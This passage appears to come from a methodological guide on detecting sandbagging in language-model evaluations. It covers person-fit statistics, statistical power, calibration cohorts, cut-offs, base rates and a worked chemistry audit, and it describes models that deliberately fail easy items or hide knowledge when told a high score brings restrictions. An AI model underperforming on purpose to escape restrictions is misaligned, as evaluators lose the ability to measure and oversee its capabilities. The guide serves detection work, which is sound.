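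Paquin and Jain point out that MMLU's writers produced its questions in subject blocks, so questions in a block share a topic, sources and a format. They argue that, for some purposes, the effective sample size is closer to the 57 subjects than to the 14,042 questions. Related questions can also share errors. Land and Bikel found mistakes from GSM8K and other sources in later benchmarks, sometimes repeated across many variants of one question. Twelve failures on such variants may all come from one wrong answer key.

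Evaluators can check whether failures share an origin by grouping them by passage, template and original source, then counting the groups. Repeated runs of the same item should also be grouped. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) counts all the answers to one item as a single outcome, because treating them as separate evidence would exaggerate the sample size. Thirty failures on one question show that the failure is stable, but not that it extends to other questions.

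### A changed model behind an API

Most evaluators reach proprietary models through an API, a connection to a service that the provider controls. The provider can change the model, compress it or route requests to different hardware without changing the model's name. If this happens partway through a test, the results combine those of two models with different abilities, much like the specialist's results in the earlier example. If it happens between calibration and testing, the model being tested no longer matches its calibration record.

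The model whose TruthfulQA answers changed on 33.6% of items in two months is a possible case. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues expected resampling to change 2.0% of answers, but the median change among the models they retested on the same benchmark was 25%. It isn't clear which figure is the right comparison for this model, so the evidence is weaker than the gap between 33.6% and 2.0% suggests. A benchmark with more stable scoring would have given a clearer answer.

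An evaluator can guard against this by asking a fixed set of reference questions at the start and end of every test, with the same settings and scoring. Repeating those questions on the same day would show how much the results can be expected to differ by chance.

### What to check before considering a strategy

These checks vary greatly in cost, and some make others unnecessary. A sensible order is:

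1. Read the raw answers behind the surprising results. Correct any formatting and judging errors, rerun truncated answers, and count refusals separately.
2. Repeat the reference questions to confirm that the model and its settings have not changed.
3. Check the answer keys. Find out what other capable models answered, and have someone solve the questions without seeing the key.
4. Group the failures by correct answer, topic, passage and source. Reorder the options if the model seems to favour a letter.
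5. Estimate separate abilities for the main subjects and recalculate the misfit.
6. Reword the easy questions that the model failed and the hard ones it passed, and give both versions to other models as well.
7. Write new questions on any topic where failures remain, and ask them in several formats.

The evaluator should apply each correction to every item it affects, including the ones the model passed, and then recalculate l_z. If the misfit disappears, no strategy is needed to explain it. If it remains, the evaluator should next change what the model has reason to believe about the test while keeping the questions the same.

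An evaluator could ask the same easy questions under four conditions: with no added text, with an irrelevant note, with a statement that a high score will lead to restrictions on the model, and with a statement that a low score will. A wrong answer key or a gap in training should produce the same failures in all four. A model confused by long prompts should do worse with any of the three additions. Deliberate underperformance becomes much more plausible if the model fails only when told that a high score will lead to restrictions. It would be more plausible still if this happened across unrelated topics and in several formats, because ordinary causes tend to be tied to a particular topic or format.

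Two results would be harder to interpret. If the model fails in all four conditions, it might still be underperforming, since it could recognise the questions as a test without any added text. If it fails only on dangerous topics, it may lack the knowledge or it may be hiding it. Harmless questions that require the same knowledge can help distinguish these explanations. A model that can explain a reaction when asked about making fertiliser, but gets the same chemistry wrong when the question mentions explosives, has the knowledge. The evaluator would still have to find out whether the wrong answers come from safety training that discourages help with explosives or from an attempt to look less capable.

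## Statistical power and false alarms

All of these checks start from a result that looks unusual, and whether a result looks unusual depends partly on chance. A test with too few items will often miss real underperformance, while a poor baseline or a large number of tests will produce false alarms. Before running an audit, an evaluator can estimate how likely each mistake is.

### How many items a test needs

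Power is the probability that a test detects a departure of a given size when there is one. Suppose the difficulty baseline predicts that a model will pass 95% of a set of easy items, and the evaluator wants to know whether its true pass rate is lower. The usual formula for the number of items is

n = [(z_α √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_β √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

Here p₀ is the expected pass rate and p₁ is the lower rate that the test should be able to detect. A false-alarm rate of 5% makes z_α 1.645, and a power of 80% makes z_β 0.84. The number of items rises steeply as the fall gets smaller:

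| True pass rate | Items needed | Failures expected at 95% | Failures expected at the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 43 | 2 | 6 |
| 90% | 150 | 7.5 | 15 |
| 92% | 380 | 19 | 30 |
| 93% | 820 | 41 | 57 |
| 94% | 3,100 | 155 | 186 |

The last row describes a model that deliberately fails about 1% of the easy items it would otherwise pass. Few benchmarks have enough easy items to detect that.

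The formula slightly overstates power for small tests, because failures come in whole numbers. With 150 items, an ordinary model would fail 12 or more about 7% of the time, so the evaluator has to set the threshold at 13 failures. The test then has a false-alarm rate of 3.9% and a power of only 75%. Reaching 80% power takes about 180 items.

Strong models also leave few failures to analyse. A model that passes 97% of the 544 tasks written by Kelly and colleagues fails about 16 of them. If the baseline predicts that a quarter of those failures will fall on the easier half of the tasks, the evaluator would need to see at least eight there to reject the baseline at the 5% level. If failures were unrelated to difficulty, the evaluator would see eight or more only 60% of the time. Harder tasks would produce more failures and make the pattern easier to test.

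### Related items and uncertain baselines

The formula treats items as independent. If they come in groups of four, with a correlation of 0.5 between results within a group, the variance is 2.5 times as large, so the number of items required rises from 150 to 375.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured this effect with Anthropic's models. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, the standard error was 3.05 times as large once the calculation allowed for shared passages. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which repeats the same mathematics problems in ten languages, and 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. The number of items needed rises with the square of this ratio, so 150 items would become about 1,400 with DROP's ratio, 530 with MGSM's and 180 with RACE-H's. These are probably overestimates for a difficulty-adjusted test, because questions in the same group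 are often similarly hard and the baseline already allows for that.

The baseline is also an estimate. If the expected rate of 95% has a standard error of one percentage point, detecting a fall to 90% takes about 200 items instead of 150. With a standard error of 1.5 points it takes about 340 items, and with 2 points about 14,000. For a fall to 94%, no number of items gives 80% power if the standard error is above 0.4 points.

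Errors of this size are easy to make. On the earlier 200-item test, with 40 items at each of five difficulties, the estimated ability of a model with θ = 1 has a standard error of about 0.14. This error alone makes the model's expected pass rate on items with b = −1 uncertain by 0.9 percentage points.

Scoring can add another error that testing more items does not remove. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) examines evaluations in which a language model judges the answers. In its safety and ideology applications, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than those that allowed for factors such as the choice of judge and the wording of its prompt. Adding items narrows the usual confidence interval without making the judge more accurate, so the interval becomes more misleading. Using several judges and prompts addresses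 the problem more directly.

### What repeated runs can add

Repeated runs reduce only the variation between runs. If 70% of the variance in the results comes from differences between runs, a test that needs 150 items with one run each would need about 66 with five runs each. If only 7% does, it would still need about 141. An evaluator can measure this share with two runs per item before paying for more.

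Repeated failures also make the data seem to contain more information than they do. Kelly and colleagues recorded 5,552 wrong answers from their 18 models, but these came from only 1,492 combinations of model and task.

Repeats are more useful for comparing one model's answers to the same items under two conditions. Miller gives the number of questions for a paired comparison of this kind:

n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

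Here δ is the smallest difference the test should detect, the two σ² terms are the average variances between runs in each condition, and K is the number of runs per question. ω² measures how much the true difference between conditions varies from question to question, and more runs do not reduce it. In Miller's example with 198 questions, increasing the runs per question from one to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points, and unlimited runs would lower it only to 6.6.

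When the two conditions involve the same model, ω² is often small, because hard questions tend to be hard in both. Wang found that in paired comparisons, even of different models, variation between runs usually matters more than the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a typical pair of models must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant in an unpaired test. Pairing the questions and averaging over runs reduces this to between 2 and 4 points.

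Setting the temperature to zero does not replace repeated runs. Miller gives the example of true-or-false questions whose pass probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero, every probability becomes 0 or 1, which removes the variation between runs but triples the variance between questions.

Repeated runs can also improve the calibration, although they do not add independent test-takers. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) simulates calibration from each test-taker's probability of passing instead of a single pass or failure. Under the Rasch model, two test-takers were enough to recover the item values almost perfectly, whereas calibration from single answers required at least 64. But the simulation assumed the evaluator knew each probability to within about one percentage point. Estimating a probability near 50% that precisely would take about 2,500 runs of each item,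 unless the evaluator could read it directly from the model's output probabilities. The simulated test-takers also followed the Rasch model exactly. With two real models, an evaluator could not tell whether an item was hard in general or only for those two.

### How many models the calibration needs

Researchers who calibrate human tests usually have far more test-takers than researchers who study language models. Chen and colleagues simulated samples of 500 to 2,000 people. Braeken and van Laar used samples of 1,000 and 4,000, which are about the minimum and typical sizes for one country in international school surveys. Most of the language-model studies described earlier used between 12 and about 200 models, with Zhou and colleagues using 12.

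In simulations by Takayama and Shimizu, the uncertainty in item values fell with the square root of the number of test-takers. For an item with b = −1 and a = 1.5, and a cohort whose abilities follow a standard bell curve, the approximate effect is:

| Models in the cohort | Standard error of the difficulty | Plausible pass rates for a model with θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.52 | 81% to 99% |
| 50 | 0.25 | 91% to 98% |
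| 192 | 0.13 | 93% to 97% |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 94% to 96% |

These figures assume that the evaluator already knows the item's discrimination and that the models are independent, and neither assumption is realistic. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) ran 18,000 simulation conditions based on six benchmarks. The estimation methods that could handle large benchmarks sometimes gave unreliable item values and rankings when the cohort was small or its abilities did not follow a bell curve.

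Many models in a typical cohort are related. Of the 192 that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used, 36 came from Alibaba, 19 from Mistral, 17 from OpenAI and 16 from Google. If results on an item had a correlation of 0.1 between models from the same developer, after allowing for ability, the 192 models would provide about as much information as 81 independent ones. At a correlation of 0.2, they would provide about as much as 51. The models are probably even less independent than this, because developers build on each other's work. For example, several of the models listed under Nous Research and NVIDIA are versions of Meta's Llama.

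Evaluators can therefore drop many models without losing much information. Keeping no more than five per developer would leave 103 of the 192. At a correlation of 0.1, those 103 would also provide about as much information as 81 independent models. Public leaderboards include many more models but have the same problem. Takayama and Shimizu combined results for 6,544 model entries and cautioned that these are not independently developed families. Models derived from Mistral's formed a visible group in their results.

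Discrimination is harder to estimate than difficulty, and errors in it can cause false alarms. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their cohort, the top HarmBench items kept 38% of their discrimination. If an item with b = −1 and a fitted discrimination of 3 were overestimated by the same proportion, its true discrimination would be 1.14. The baseline would predict that a model with θ = 1 fails the item about once in 400 attempts, but the true rate would be about one in 11. If the item kept 76% of its discrimination, as the HarmBench items did with priors, the true rate would be about one in 100. The full cohort should give more stable estimates than either half, but the items that appear to discriminate best will still tend to be the most overestimated.

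Giving all items the same discrimination may therefore be safer in a small cohort. In *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) fitted IRT models to results from 172 language models on 217,268 questions. The two- and three-parameter models predicted held-out answers no better than the Rasch model, probably because there were too few test-takers. An evaluator could calculate person fit with both equal and fitted discriminations, and be wary of a flag that appears only with the fitted ones.

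Human ratings of difficulty can be just as imprecise. Kelly and colleagues had four people attempt the original task in each of 136 families, and all four succeeded on 86 of those tasks. A task that all four people solve could still have a true pass rate as low as 40%.

### Setting the cut-off

For a 10% false-alarm rate, the textbook cut-off for l_z is −1.28, but the correct cut-off in Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' cohort was −0.87. An evaluator who used −1.28 there would have had fewer false alarms than intended and missed more of the cautious runs. On a multiple-choice test where lucky guesses lower l_z, the same cut-off could flag too many ordinary models. The cut-off should therefore come from data on the same test.

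An empirical cut-off is uncertain. Seventeen of the 171 models were at or below −0.87, so the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 15%. A 1% cut-off would depend on the one or two most extreme models. If the evaluator used the second-lowest value, the true rate could be anywhere between 0.1% and 3%.

Evaluators can use simulation to set stricter cut-offs. Braeken and van Laar simulated samples with no random responders and set the cut-off for the traditional method so that it flagged 5% of them. An evaluator can similarly simulate thousands of ordinary answer patterns at the suspect model's ability. Unlike real answer patterns, the simulated ones follow the IRT model perfectly, so the evaluator should check the cut-off on real AI models that were not used in the calibration.

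### How certain the detection rates are

The sandbagging experiments used few runs, so their detection rates are also uncertain. The following 95% intervals are for the l_z test of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues:

| Runs | Flagged | Plausible detection rates |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted, plain prompt | 10 of 11 | 62% to 98% |
| Targeted, persona | 10 of 10 | 72% to 100% |
| Targeted, incentive | 8 of 10 | 49% to 94% |
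| Uniform, plain prompt | 2 of 11 | 5% to 48% |
| Uniform, incentive | 7 of 10 | 40% to 89% |

The test detected selective caution much more often than chance would explain, but these results don't establish whether one targeted prompt was easier to detect than another. The two uniform rows differ more clearly. A gap this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time, although it stands out partly because it is the largest gap among several possible comparisons.

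Pooling the three targeted prompts gives 28 of 31 and a narrower interval, 75% to 97%. That interval is probably too narrow, because the same models seem to appear under each prompt. Measuring a 90% detection rate to within five percentage points would take about 140 independent models.

### Base rates

A detection rate is the chance that a sandbagging model gets a flag. An evaluator usually wants to know the reverse, the chance that a flagged model is sandbagging, which also depends on how common sandbagging is. With 90% detection and 10% false alarms, the results for 1,000 models would be:

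| Models that sandbag | Sandbagging models flagged | Ordinary models flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 99 | 8% |
| 10% | 90 | 90 | 50% |

If 1% of models sandbag, more than nine in ten flags are false alarms. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% would raise the share of correct flags to 48% if the test still detected 90% of sandbagging models, but a stricter cut-off would normally lower that detection rate.

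The absence of a flag can also be weak evidence that a model isn't sandbagging. If the test detects 90% of sandbagging models, an unflagged model's chance of sandbagging falls from 1% to about 0.1%. At the 35% detection rate for uniform caution, it falls only to about 0.7%.

Nobody knows what share of models sandbag, and the mixture method described earlier could estimate that share only for a specified kind of underperformance. An evaluator can instead assume several values for the share and report how the conclusion changes.

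A second test helps only if it can fail for different reasons. If two independent tests with these rates both flagged the model, the chance would rise from 1% to 45%. Running l_z twice on the same items would not raise it that far, because a wrong answer key would affect both results.

### Many tests at once

An evaluator who tests 20 models on ten topics with three statistics runs 600 tests. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, about 30 of them would be false alarms if every model were ordinary. A single model tested on ten topics has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm.

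The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. Holm's method gives the same protection with slightly more power. It compares the smallest p-value with the error rate divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with the error rate divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The Benjamini-Hochberg method allows more false alarms but limits their expected share among the flagged results, which suits a first screening. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, applies either Holm's method or the Benjamini-Hochberg method to every comparison, including those the user might not have reported.

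The number of items needed grows much more slowly than the number of tests being corrected for. Detecting a fall from 95% to 90% takes about 150 easy items per topic without correction, about 265 with a Bonferroni correction for ten topics, and about 460 with a correction for 600 tests.

No correction can account for tests that the evaluator tried and forgot, or for a cut-off chosen after seeing the results. Writing down the analysis beforehand avoids both problems. The plan for *Below-Chance Blindness*, for example, divided a 1% error rate by 12, the number of combinations of model and subject, and required at least three significant results before below-chance scores would count as a plausible sign of sandbagging. It also covered how the conclusion might change if refusals counted as wrong answers. The researcher found the preference for certain letters in an unplanned analysis, and so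 tested it again in a new preregistered study.

### A worked audit

Suppose an auditor suspects that a new model deliberately fails some easy questions on a chemistry test. The auditor has results on the same test from a cohort as varied as the one Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used. Before questioning the model, the auditor writes down the following plan.

The test has 480 easy items, which the model should pass 95% of the time, and 120 harder items whose difficulty is within about one unit of the model's ability. The harder items give an estimate of that ability with a standard error of about 0.14, which makes the 95% baseline uncertain by about one percentage point. The easy items come in pairs from the same source. With a correlation of 0.2 within pairs, they provide as much information as 400 independent items.

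The auditor calibrates on about 100 models, with no more than five from any developer and none from the suspect model's developer. The auditor can then use most of the remaining models to check the cut-off.

Because sandbagging may be rare, the auditor accepts a false-alarm rate of only 1%. An ordinary model should fail about 24 easy items, and the main test flags the suspect model if it fails 41 or more. This gives about 81% power to detect a fall to a 90% pass rate on these items. The auditor applies the same rule to about 90 unused models, adjusting the expected number of failures to each model's ability. The test should flag about one of them, so four or more flags would suggest that the baseline is wrong. To check the power, the auditor runs many trials, each turning a random 5% of an ordinary model's easy passes into failures, and confirms that the test flags about 80% of them.

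The model answers all 600 items twice, at the start and end of the audit. Only the first run counts towards the main test, because the calibration used one answer per item. Comparing the two runs shows how much the results vary when nothing has changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a similar null test on two samples of the same model.

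The plan also treats a shortfall of up to three percentage points as negligible. With 26 or fewer failures, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that the shortfall is smaller than that. A count from 27 to 40 is inconclusive. Even a low count does not rule out uniform underperformance, so the auditor also compares the model's estimated ability with its past record.

If 1% of models underperform to this extent, a flag raises the probability that a given model is one of them to about 45%. The auditor then checks for wrong answer keys, scoring errors and the other ordinary causes, and recalculates the result. If the shortfall remains, the model answers the 480 easy items again with each of the three added texts described earlier. Suppose it passes 90% with no added text but 95% when told that a low score will lead to restrictions, a gain of 24 items. If about 2.8% of answers change between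 identical runs, that gain is nearly four standard errors, which is well beyond chance even after correcting for three comparisons.

The whole audit takes 2,640 answers from the suspect model. Before concluding anything about motive, the auditor should repeat the decisive comparison on new easy questions from other sources, in case the effect depends on something peculiar to the first set.
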